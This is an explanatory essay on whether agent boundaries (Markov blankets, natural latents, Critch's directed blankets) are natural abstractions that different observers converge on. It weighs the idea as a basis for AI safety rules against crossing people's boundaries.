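# Agent boundaries as natural abstractions that different observers converge on

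## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An agent boundary divides the world into an agent (a system that senses, acts and pursues goals), its surroundings, and the layer through which the two affect each other. A bacterium's boundary is at its membrane, and a person's is somewhere near the skin. Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to respect these boundaries, hoping that a system with a poor grasp of human values would still leave people's bodies and minds alone. But there are very many ways to divide the world into agents and surroundings, and a rule against crossing a person's boundary forbids different things under each. One proposed answer is that a few divisions stand out because very different learners arrive at them independently.

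### Many lines around one person

One could draw the boundary of a person walking with a stick in several places. It could follow the skin, or extend to the coat, the glasses and the stick, through which the person feels the pavement. A narrower boundary could leave out hair, fingernails and the contents of the gut. It is also logically possible to draw a boundary around the hand and the stick together, or around the person and a friend walking alongside. If an AI system has to obey a rule against crossing this person's boundary, knocking the stick away breaks the rule under some of these definitions but not others. The same problem arises for a cell in living tissue, where one could draw the boundary at the cell's membrane, around one of its internal parts, or around the whole tissue.

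Looking more closely at an object does not settle where its boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the boundary of your own body" and the edges of a mountain among boundaries whose exact location can be unclear. Its 2013 version goes further, saying that the surface of any physical object is roughly an imaginary line around a swarm of particles, drawn as if joining dots. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a corresponding point about agents in episode 15 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022). Theorists of agency usually assume a "Cartesian boundary" between an agent and its environment, but Wentworth observes that no fundamental barrier in physics corresponds to it.

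A scene can be described by *n* variables, such as the angle of the stick or the temperature of the left hand. Each variable goes either inside or outside the boundary, so there are 2ⁿ possible divisions (two of them leave one side empty). Ten variables allow 1,024 divisions. Three hundred allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the layer in between gets its own label, the count rises to 3ⁿ. Most of these divisions are absurd. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, borrows from philosophy the example of an object made of a bit of Jupiter, a bit of Mars and a bit of Wentworth's hat. But until someone explains why such divisions are absurd, a rule against crossing "the" boundary has no definite content.

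Before the counting, an observer also has to choose which variables to use. The researcher who writes as davidad, one of the main advocates of boundaries in AI safety, insists in a comment under one of the posts discussed below that boundaries partition a causal model (a diagram of which variables influence which) rather than physical space. Two observers who describe the same street with different variables therefore have different sets of divisions to choose from.

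### What a Markov blanket does and does not settle

Attempts to define boundaries mathematically usually start from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar, illustrates the idea with three variables. Wentworth describes in AXRP how a molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it detects sugar and loses them at a steady rate. The number of phosphates therefore tracks the sugar outside, and the machinery inside the cell responds to that number.

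Let *O* be the sugar outside, high or low with equal probability, *M* the state of the surface molecule, and *I* the signal inside. Suppose that *M* matches *O* nine times in ten and that *I* matches *M* nine times in ten. When sugar is high, the inner signal is high with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When sugar is low, the figure is 0.18. So an observer who knows only the outside can predict a good deal about the inside. Now let the observer look at the surface. If *M* is high, the inner signal is high with probability 0.9, whatever the sugar is doing. In symbols,

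P(*I*, *O* | *M*) = P(*I* | *M*) × P(*O* | *M*),

and *M* is a Markov blanket between *I* and *O*. The inner signal cannot play that part between the other two. Given a high *I*, the surface molecule is high with probability 0.99 if sugar is high and only 0.5 if it is low, so the sugar still carries news about the surface.

The condition therefore rules out some divisions, but it allows far too many. In a model where variables interact directly only with their neighbours, as things do in physical space, one can choose almost any set of variables as the inside, and their neighbours will form a Markov blanket around it. A cubic metre of air in the corner of a room has one. Wentworth says of the blankets in his own theory, "You could take any surface you want." A Markov blanket makes precise the claim that a layer separates two regions, but the proposal also needs a reason to prefer the skin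 to a box of air, which the blanket doesn't provide.

### Good summaries

The proposed reason comes from a theory of abstraction, in which an abstraction is a short summary of one part of the world that keeps what an observer needs to predict other parts. In Wentworth's examples, a water bottle contains something like a mole of particles, but about six numbers, for its position and orientation, cover nearly everything that matters to someone across the room. A loose lid adds at most six more. A gear in a gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. For a gas in a sealed box, the energy, number of molecules and volume are enough, because collisions scramble everything else.

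The length of the summary depends on where the boundary is drawn. Six numbers are enough for the bottle because its parts move together. If the boundary instead enclosed the left half of the bottle and an equal volume of the air beside it, six numbers would no longer be enough once the air moved separately, for example when someone opened a window. Wentworth writes in a set of slides that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". On this view, a boundary is good when a short summary of what lies inside it can be used to predict what lies outside.

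The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world supports a limited set of good summaries and that a wide variety of observers will learn them. An observer here is any system that learns a model of the world, whether a person, an animal or a machine. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts: most physical systems have summaries much smaller than themselves, people use these summaries in everyday thought and language, and many kinds of mind learn approximately the same ones. He called the first two parts empirical and hoped to establish the third, convergence, largely by proving theorems. He and David Lorell have since published some theorems about "natural latents", hidden variables of a kind that different learners should share. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research,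 estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the agenda.

One of Wentworth's arguments for the hypothesis is based on how young children learn words. A child hears the word "apple" once or twice, with an apple in view, and then uses it more or less correctly. By Wentworth's rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting megabyte-sized images into apples and non-apples, and a learner who considered them all would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. The child must therefore start with a very short list of things a word could mean. The list of possible boundaries must also be short, or people couldn't point at a cup and expect to be understood. The argument doesn't establish where these short lists come from. They might reflect the structure of the world or the structure of human brains, which parent and child share.

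### Three claims

Applied to boundaries, the proposal comes to three separate claims.

1. Some boundaries are better summaries of the world than others.
2. Different observers find the same ones.
3. A rule stated in terms of those boundaries is therefore well defined.

The claims about summaries and about observers are Wentworth's hypothesis with "boundary" in place of "abstraction". He makes the connection himself, writing that an agent is an abstraction and that its "Cartesian boundary is essentially an abstraction boundary." The claim about rules comes mainly from people working on safety proposals. Chris Lakin, in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), wrote that agent boundaries "seem to be a natural abstraction representing the safety and autonomy of agents". Lakin's examples were a bacterium, which needs an intact membrane to survive, a nation, which needs intact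 borders to remain sovereign, and a mind, which needs to be able to resist manipulation to keep its integrity. A little over a year earlier, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad wrote that he was optimistic about a certain kind of safety specification because of "recent progress toward formalizing a natural abstraction of boundaries", which he credited to Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. He has since replaced most of that draft with the plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme funded by the British government.

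In a later exchange, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin divided the job into locating the important boundaries in the world and then protecting them, and suggested that Markov blankets are a natural abstraction for locating them. davidad agreed. Critch, who formally defined boundaries, similarly thinks they probably "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do (quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, 2023).

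These writers mostly take the idea of convergence from Wentworth. Lakin's examples show that one word fits a bacterium, a nation and a mind, but not that an observer who had never met the word would draw those three boundaries. The conclusion about rules also doesn't follow from agreement alone, because it requires good boundaries to be few and well separated. A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), says that each environment has "a specific, discrete set of abstractions" and that agents do not pick from a continuum. If that is wrong, two observers could agree about every ordinary case while drawing slightly different boundaries, and a dispute over a rule would arise exactly where those boundaries differ. Even if it is right, the skin, the skin plus the stick, and the household may all be good summaries, and observers could agree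 on that list without agreeing which entry the rule is about.

### Objects, agents and things worth protecting

The word "boundary" has a broad meaning in this literature. Critch's examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. We need to distinguish at least three kinds of boundary, because evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

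An object boundary surrounds something that holds together and moves as a unit, such as a cup or a stone. An agent boundary surrounds something that senses, acts and pursues goals. To find one, an observer has to work out not only what moves together but also which events count as the system's perceptions and which as its actions. A walker's stick and coat both move with the walker, but only the stick is a means of sensing the pavement. A protected boundary is one that a safety proposal would forbid an AI system to cross or damage without consent. davidad's protected boundaries are mainly those of moral patients (beings whose treatment matters for their own sake), which means people first and then, to some degree, animals, plants and perhaps institutions.

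These kinds of boundary overlap but don't match. *E. coli* has an agent boundary by most accounts, yet people routinely use antibiotics to breach it. A garden fence may deserve protection though it surrounds no single object and no agent. One commenter on davidad's exchange with Lakin doubts that anyone could simply discover the protected boundaries of property or of a municipality, since these depend on law and custom and vary greatly from place to place. The same commenter asks when a fetus acquires its own boundary. An experiment in which infants and monkeys both treat a cup as one thing would support the claim that different observers converge on the boundaries of cups, but it wouldn't settle the cases of the fetus or the stick.

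A puzzle from the discussion under Lakin's post shows how an agent boundary differs from a protected one, even when observers agree on where the boundary is. Viruses generally do not tear through a cell's membrane; the cell takes them in, as it takes in nutrients. Even if two observers agreed exactly on the membrane's location, they could not tell from the membrane alone that a virus entering the cell is a violation and a nutrient entering it is not.

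### What agreement between observers would show

Convergence means that different observers arrive at the same abstraction without copying it from one another. How much it proves depends on what else they have in common. Suppose two copies of one neural network, trained on the same photographs, outline the same objects. They would have done so whether or not those outlines stood out in the world, and so the agreement shows almost nothing. In the language of probability, the weight of the evidence is the ratio

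P(agreement | the boundary stands out in the world) / P(agreement | it does not),

and for the two copies both terms are close to 1. Observers with different bodies, different data and different purposes have fewer other reasons to agree, which makes the lower term smaller and the evidence stronger.

Disagreement between observers is stronger evidence against the hypothesis when the observers are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two learners that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only the colour learner forms a concept of blue, the difference in cameras explains why, so the result doesn't count against the hypothesis. A disagreement would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis if two people with the same eyesight looked at the same scene for the same purpose and drew different outlines.

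The essay's clearest example varies only the goal. Two agents play on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and can flip the squares one at a time. One agent scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a black centre and a white rim. If they have too little memory to treat every square separately, the first would probably come to represent the grid as top and bottom, and the second as centre and rim. There are 2³⁶ ways to split the grid in two, about 69 billion, and each agent settles on the one that helps it score. The critic concludes that convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, and that a hypothesis with all those conditions comes close to saying that identical systems think alike.

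The defender accepts part of this. Observers do need to face mostly the same environment, but they need not share goals or constraints, and a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. Different senses should only slow convergence. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they had the instruments. All this applies only to capable, general-purpose agents. Narrow ones, like the players on the grid, may use only a fraction of the available abstractions. This qualification defends the hypothesis against the grid example but makes it harder to test, because the most capable general learners anyone can examine are people and AI systems that learned largely from what people wrote and photographed.

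Observers may therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the world's own structure. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates this with an analogy from evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike because the same shape helps each of them swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. Observers likewise share a merely convergent abstraction because they have similar bodies, data or training, and other observers might lack it.

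The essay sorts what observers can share into layers. All learners in this universe share the same physics. Fewer live at the human scale of roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram, fewer still have similar senses, and some AI systems also share the record of human language and culture. According to the essay, aliens who shared only physics with us should discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Only aliens who also lived at a similar scale and acted in similar surroundings should arrive at "agents" and "boundaries", and only those who studied us should arrive at chairs, money and promises. If this is right, object boundaries have a better claim to be natural than agent boundaries do. One commenter proposes a stricter test, under which an abstraction counts as natural only if learners reach it through pressures that nearly all of them face, namely to predict well and to use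 little time and memory.

Someone writing a safety rule may be unable to tell a merely convergent boundary from a natural one. A person and an AI system trained on human data could agree on every case anyone thinks to try, but they might agree because of that data. A later system that perceived through different instruments, or planned over milliseconds or centuries, could then draw different boundaries on the same street without being mistaken.

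## Why would independent learners arrive at the same boundaries?

Wentworth argues that observers with limited memory should tend to settle on the same few boundaries, because an observer needs to remember little about what a well-placed boundary encloses. He first worked out the idea for a single flower. Later he and Lorell proved theorems about when the hidden variables in two observers' models must match.

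### Keeping track of a flower

Suppose a computer simulates a garden molecule by molecule, and a user draws a line around one flower at the start. Wentworth asks how a program could identify the molecules that make up that flower at any later moment. The obvious rules fail. The program can't follow the original molecules, because a flower steadily replaces them, and it can't watch the original spot, because the flower may move. A search for something that looks the same can pick out a neighbouring flower, and it fails when the original wilts. A search for a region of dense matter fails when the flower is submerged in water, because water is dense too.

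His own solution divides the simulation's variables into those inside the boundary (*X*), those far away (*Y*) and the noisy ones in between. The noise wipes out most of what *X* could reveal about *Y*. What survives is a short summary *f*(*X*), for which

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

The boundary extends through time as well as space, so it can move with the flower, lag behind it or wander off. Wentworth proposes that the flower's true boundary is a local minimum of summary length, meaning that slightly different boundaries starting from the same drawing need longer summaries.

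Suppose an object has twelve stable bits, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Two describe its surface, which affects the light and air around it. The other ten describe its internal arrangement, which leaves no trace outside. Someone then carries the object across the room. If the boundary moves with the object, an observer needs a summary of two bits. If the boundary stays behind, the object becomes one of the things far away, and its ten internal bits match the ten that the boundary enclosed at the start. The summary must then include those ten too, for a total of twelve bits. If the boundary follows the object but loses a fragment holding three internal bits, the summary takes five bits.

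The observer doesn't have to know any of the ten bits. Someone who has never looked at the veins in a petal still expects the same pattern tomorrow, and the criterion requires only that expectation. For the same reason, molecular turnover doesn't change the boundary, which follows the pattern, and the pattern stays the same as new molecules replace old ones.

A petal and a whole flower both pass the test, and Wentworth accepts both as objects. The user's first drawing determines which one the program tracks. He rejects the north half of a flower and a cubic metre of air. Five minutes later, that cubic metre could be the same place, the same molecules or the volume that has drifted with the wind, and no answer is better than the others. But he allows that a culture might have a word for the north half of a flower if, for example, that half got more sun and so carried information about something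 people cared about. A good boundary therefore depends partly on which distant things an observer wants to predict.

One reader suggested a stranger case, the flower minus a single cell. Wentworth replied that nobody would normally think of this object, but anyone could track it once it was pointed out. So the criterion is better at tracking an object than at choosing which one to track. For a person walking with a stick, it would track the body if the initial boundary were drawn around the skin, and the body and stick together if the boundary were slightly wider. Wentworth hopes a rough boundary will be enough, because a program could adjust it to the nearest minimum, but here two minima would be close together, so a rough boundary could lead to either.

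The criterion also has a loophole, because a boundary drawn to enclose every particle that touches the flower would let hardly any information escape. In the twelve-bit example, enclosing each photon that bounced off the object would cut the summary from two bits to none. Wentworth closes the loophole by adding the length of the boundary's description to the quantity being minimized, since a list of photon paths takes far more than two bits. But description length depends on the language, so two observers with different basic concepts may rank the same boundaries differently. The penalty therefore reintroduces some of the dependence on the observer that Wentworth hoped to remove.

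Wentworth called the approach formalizable but not yet formalized. It requires some uncertainty, for example, because an observer who knew every molecule and could calculate its future would not need a summary. For that case he suggested a causal version, in which the summary keeps the information needed to predict the effects of interfering with the flower. He proposed a wave in simulated water as a first test. Like the flower, the wave moves and its particles change, but it takes much less computation to simulate.

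### What two observers must share

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the later theory, gives a reason for different observers to converge. An agent in a complicated world doesn't know in advance what it will have to predict, and it can't remember everything, so it does best to keep the smallest summary of everything that might matter. If only one summary is the smallest, agents with these limits will all end up storing the same information.

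Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which there is only one. A latent is a hidden variable that an observer uses to explain what it sees. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed box. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ). Once an observer knows Λ, neither part carries further news about the other.
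- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). An observer can work out Λ from either part alone.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. An observer can estimate it precisely from either chunk of gas, and given that estimate, the remaining details of one chunk provide no further information about the other.

A natural latent must satisfy mediation, the condition that defines a Markov blanket, and also redundancy. The surface molecule of *E. coli* mediates exactly, but someone who sees only the sugar outside or only the signal inside still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the molecule, out of a possible one bit. This makes the molecule a poor natural latent even though it is a Markov blanket, so the theorems give little assurance that another observer's model would contain it.

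The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. Given a value of Bob's variable, the two parts are independent, so anything computed from the first is independent of anything computed from the second. But Alice's variable can be computed from either part, so it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. This makes a natural latent the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so the two variables carry the same information.

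Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants her variable to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use *X*₁, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁, and he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must then be a function of each part on its own, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only mediators that guarantee what Alice wants.

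The theorem guarantees only that Alice's variable can be recovered from Bob's. Bob might explain the gas by memorizing every molecule in the left-hand chunk. His memory would then determine the temperature even if he had no concept of temperature, just as a photograph of a street determines where the people are for anyone able to do the calculation. Bob would also need pressure to compress before he used Alice's variable himself. Wentworth and Lorell offer this step as an intuition about systems with limited bandwidth and have not proved it.

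*Natural Latents: The Concepts* says its argument from memory doesn't cover every case. The general properties of dogs include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers and few people could find out, yet people organize their thinking around dogs. The article's other explanation is communication. People who have met different dogs can use the same word only if it refers to something that any reasonable sample of dogs reveals, which is roughly the redundancy condition.

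### How much error the theorems allow

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. If the mediation error is ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then with two parts

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where Λ is the mediator, Λ′ is the redundant variable and H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty left about Λ′ once Λ is known.

The worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. The exception is a coin with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. Averaged over all coins, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about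 the first majority. By the theorem, the bias must determine the first majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives roughly 0.04, so the bound is loose here but still informative.

### The parts have to come from somewhere

The theorems assume that both observers make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that they "agree (or converge) on *some* way to break up" the world into those parts. The second assumption is more serious here, because drawing a boundary is mostly a matter of dividing the world into parts. If two observers already divide a street into the same people and lamp posts, the theorems help explain why they describe each one in equivalent terms, but not why they divide the street that way.

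A defender can reply that the exact choice of parts often makes no difference. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of a wooden chair. Anyone who knows the chair's shape can work out its position and orientation from a leg, the seat or a piece of the back, so almost any way of dividing the chair into parts yields the same latent. The shape is a second natural latent, shared between the chair today and the chair tomorrow. On this account, the chair counts as one object because it has these two latents. Before a gas freezes, its only natural latents are quantities such as temperature and pressure. When it freezes, a position and a shape become natural latents, and a new object appears.

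This suggests deriving the boundary by gathering every piece of the world from which one could infer the same variable. One can infer a chair's position from one of its legs but not from a patch of wall. With the walker, however, one can infer the person's position from the hand, almost as well from the coat, a little less well from the stick, and only roughly from a friend walking alongside. Where the boundary falls then depends on how much error one allows. The article's example of two gas cylinders whose pistons push against each other raises a similar difficulty. At equilibrium, the pressure is a natural latent across both cylinders, while temperature and density are shared only within each one. Pressure therefore justifies a boundary around the pair, while temperature and density justify one around each cylinder.

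One reader of the article objected that the account is circular, since you need to know which things are dogs before you can extract their general properties. The reply compares this to clustering, where an algorithm starts with a guess about which points belong together, works out the properties of each group, reassigns the points and repeats until nothing changes. Each step depends on the other, but typically only a few stable answers satisfy both. This is a fair defence, but the choice of features to use, which the reply calls a separate degree of freedom, remains open, and two observers could settle on different stable answers.

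The argument also assumes equal predictions, and it can fail when they are only nearly equal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes in a million random bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet the first observer's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and the second's is empty, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit. So nearly equal predictions, by this measure, do not guarantee nearly equal latents. A different construction of the latents partly fixes this, with a bound that grows with the number of variables.

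This counterexample matters less for familiar things. A single use of the channel would show whether the output matched, and one of the two observers would immediately change its mind. Observers who have watched the same people and cups for years have had many chances to resolve such disagreements. The risk of disagreement is greater for questions that neither has seen tested, such as whether a new implant works as part of its wearer's body or as a separate device.

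### When there is no shared variable

Some sets of parts have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias are an example. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is too little to reveal it. Any variable that could be read off the first flip would amount to the flip itself, which the other two flips don't reveal. If 1,000 flips are divided into two batches of 500, the bias does work as a natural latent, because each batch gives a good estimate of it. Observers may therefore find a shared variable among large parts of the world when there is none among small ones.

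Exact natural latents are fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects them to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that two observers could each extract, without error, from their own data and have it be the same. Wyner common information is the least information a variable must contain to explain everything the two sets of data have in common. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, which they aren't for most probability distributions. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), gives the example of Alice and Bob watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, where the intended latent is what's in the room. According to the sequel, one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact latent.

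For a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the door is open, both measures equal one bit if the cameras always agree. If they disagree one time in a hundred, the Gács–Körner figure is zero, while the Wyner figure is still 0.99 bits. Alice's reading is still an approximate latent, because it mediates exactly and Bob can guess it from his own with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The theory can offer only approximate results like this about real objects, so the size of the errors matters a great deal.

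### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Many everyday variables are redundant only in a weaker sense. Suppose that below a certain temperature, a room's mirror fogs and you get goose pimples. Once you have checked either one, you learn nothing more about the temperature from the other, but you still don't know the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent, and one that can be determined from each part alone a deterministic natural latent. Their translation theorem concerns the deterministic kind. Here, whether the room is below the threshold is an obvious deterministic substitute for its temperature. They conjectured that a substitute of similar quality always exists.

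Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen hoped to improve its error bound, but after about 20 hours they found that one step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they could neither repair the proof nor refute the result. In their numerical searches over small cases, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one.

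Lorell proved the conjecture after working on it with AI models for about a month, and published the proof in *Redux* in August 2026. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. For any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most *C* times that of any stochastic latent, where *C* is a fixed number that Lorell set at 1,771. Readers have since lowered *C* to 96, shown that it can't be below about 1.95, and proved a version for any number of variables.

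The value of *C* determines how useful the theorem is. With *C* = 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, a bound that is worthless for a yes-or-no variable like the fogged mirror. If *C* is really about 2, as the numerical searches suggest, the error would be at most about 0.02 bits. This result affects how many everyday concepts the translation theorem of September 2025 applies to, but the translation theorem itself does not depend on it.

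### Several levels at once

A single latent over a fixed set of parts describes a body poorly, because the fingers share some variables with one another, others with the hand and others with the whole person. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for such levels. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that an observer's model may contain a separate latent for every subset of the observations. To score the model on a subset, one adds up the information in all the latents that contribute to that subset and compares the total with the information in the subset itself. In a good model, the total is only slightly larger for any subset, so an observer can answer a narrow question without consulting everything it knows.

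The article's example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates all the points from one undifferentiated code scores well on the full set but badly on most smaller subsets. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and their common shape scores well on almost all of them. If two observers have perfectly scoring models, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents above it. Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case. When the scores are imperfect, information can leak between neighbouring latents, and the observers may agree on a group of related concepts but not on the boundaries between them.

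Condensation also starts from variables that the observers already share. *Condensation and relevance* gives the example of readings from scientific instruments. This is a weaker assumption than agreement about objects. The shared variables could be small patches of an image, and the theory would then pick out the sets of patches that have a common cause. But a person walking down a street moves from one patch to the next, so no fixed set of patches corresponds to that person, and observers standing in different places don't share the same patches.

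## Can a formal method find an agent's boundary without being told where it is?

Natural latents apply to gases and chairs as readily as to people, so they don't pick out an agent's perceptions, actions or goals. Researchers have proposed several formal methods that do part of this, but each depends on choices made beforehand, such as a candidate boundary, a limit on the number of objects or a list of variables.

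### A blanket with a direction

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines the boundary of a living system as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". His definition splits the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the environment, *E*;
- the passive boundary, *P*, which the environment mostly controls and which carries perceptions;
- the active boundary, *A*, which the interior mostly controls and which carries actions;
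- the interior, *V*, which he calls the viscera.

In *E. coli*, the surface molecules that detect sugar would belong to *P*, and the whip-like tails that propel the cell would belong to *A*. No real boundary separates inside from outside perfectly, so Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

Infiltration = Agg I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

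Here I(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the number of bits an observer who already knows *Z* learns about *X* from *Y*, and Agg combines the values for all moments, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next interior state and next action, beyond what the system's present interior, actions and perceptions provide. Exfiltration is the information the interior provides about the environment's next state and the system's next perceptions, beyond what the present actions, perceptions and environment provide.

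Suppose a poison is present outside a cell half the time, at random, and the cell's receptors can't detect it. If the poison always gets through the membrane and leaves an unmistakable trace, infiltration is one bit per moment. If it gets through one time in ten, infiltration is about 0.05 bits.

The last part of the definition concerns survival. A decision rule takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The environment isn't an input, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only when infiltration is zero. A system counts as living if some such rule describes it well over a period of time and its own actions help keep the description accurate. A cell that swims into acid and bursts no longer fits its old rule. The rule doesn't have to be a good strategy, since Critch measures only how well it predicts what the system does.

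The rule also helps with the earlier puzzle about viruses and nutrients. Critch, who suspects that living things tend to settle on respect for boundaries as a norm, gives the example of two paramecia exchanging DNA. The DNA crosses a boundary, but the exchange violates neither cell if each opened by following its own decision rule. A virus also enters through the cell's ordinary intake, but it then damages the rule that let it in.

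Scott Garrabrant admired the definition but doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive. The inside and the outside may both control some parts, and there may be other parts that neither controls. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, to assign each part to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant found this too approximate.

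A more basic limitation is that the measures test a division someone has already proposed, and they accept many of the same unwanted divisions as an ordinary Markov blanket does. In a simulated world where things directly affect only their neighbours, we could surround the earlier cubic metre of air with two thin layers and call the outer one *P* and the inner one *A*. Infiltration and exfiltration would both be zero, and the local physics would provide a decision rule that never fails. The air would count as a living system unless we admitted only rules that resemble decisions, and Critch leaves the choice of rules open. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified account of his definition, notes that it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance.

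The measures also depend on which histories of the world one considers possible. If the poison always gets through but is present only one moment in a thousand, infiltration falls to about 0.01 bits, so a defenceless cell in a clean world scores better than a well-defended cell in a dirty one. One researcher raised this objection while considering how to apply the measures to Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which blob-like patterns glide about. If a glider crosses empty space in every history considered, many wrong divisions will leak very little. Adding bullets for the glider to dodge would expose them, but someone has to decide which bullets are realistic. The researcher proposed starting from a causal model of the mechanisms in that world, such as guns and food sources, and testing boundaries by intervening on those mechanisms.

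### Agents that move

Unlike the box of air, most agents move around. Sam Eisenstat argues that a Markov blanket can't surround an agent whose path depends on what it meets. The alignment researcher Abram Demski published this argument in November 2023. In a model whose variables are the physical contents of small regions of space at particular moments, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. It can surround a stone lying still, or a train that runs exactly to its timetable, because we know in advance which regions they will occupy.

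Suppose a mouse in a corridor steps left or right depending on what it smells, so that after one step it is in one of two places. A Markov blanket that encloses both places also encloses empty space, while one that encloses only one of them will sometimes miss the mouse. After ten steps, the mouse could be in any of eleven places, so a blanket certain to contain it would also enclose ten empty ones.

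Waiting to see which way the mouse goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is defined by a model's probabilities before the values of its variables are known. Once an observer knows every value, no variable gives any further information about another, so any set of variables is trivially a blanket. The model could instead include a variable for "the mouse at time *t*", wherever the mouse is, but whoever built it would need to have found the mouse already.

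Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world that makes the inside and the outside independent, not just a cut through a diagram of variables. The temperature of the mouse's skin is one such quantity, even though the regions that determine it change as the mouse moves. Demski added that someone could know that the skin's temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He accepted that the original argument had wrongly assumed that blankets fit neatly onto a causal model, and the title of his post now makes an exception for non-causal blankets. Wentworth accepted that the simplest setup doesn't specify where the agent is, and he didn't have a full answer.

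A drawback of this reply is that quantities calculated from the whole state of the world may not fit into a causal diagram, where arrows show what affects what and so distinguish inputs from outputs. In Critch's definition, which Demski mainly had in mind, perceptions and actions depend on the direction of influence. A safety rule also needs that direction to distinguish an AI system that injures someone from one that only predicts the injury.

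### Blankets in models and in the world

Philosophers and neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by minimizing a quantity related to how surprising their sensations are. In a 2013 paper, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. His procedure picked the eight most densely connected particles, labelled them internal, and traced a Markov blanket around them. On a plot, the blanket looks like a cell membrane.

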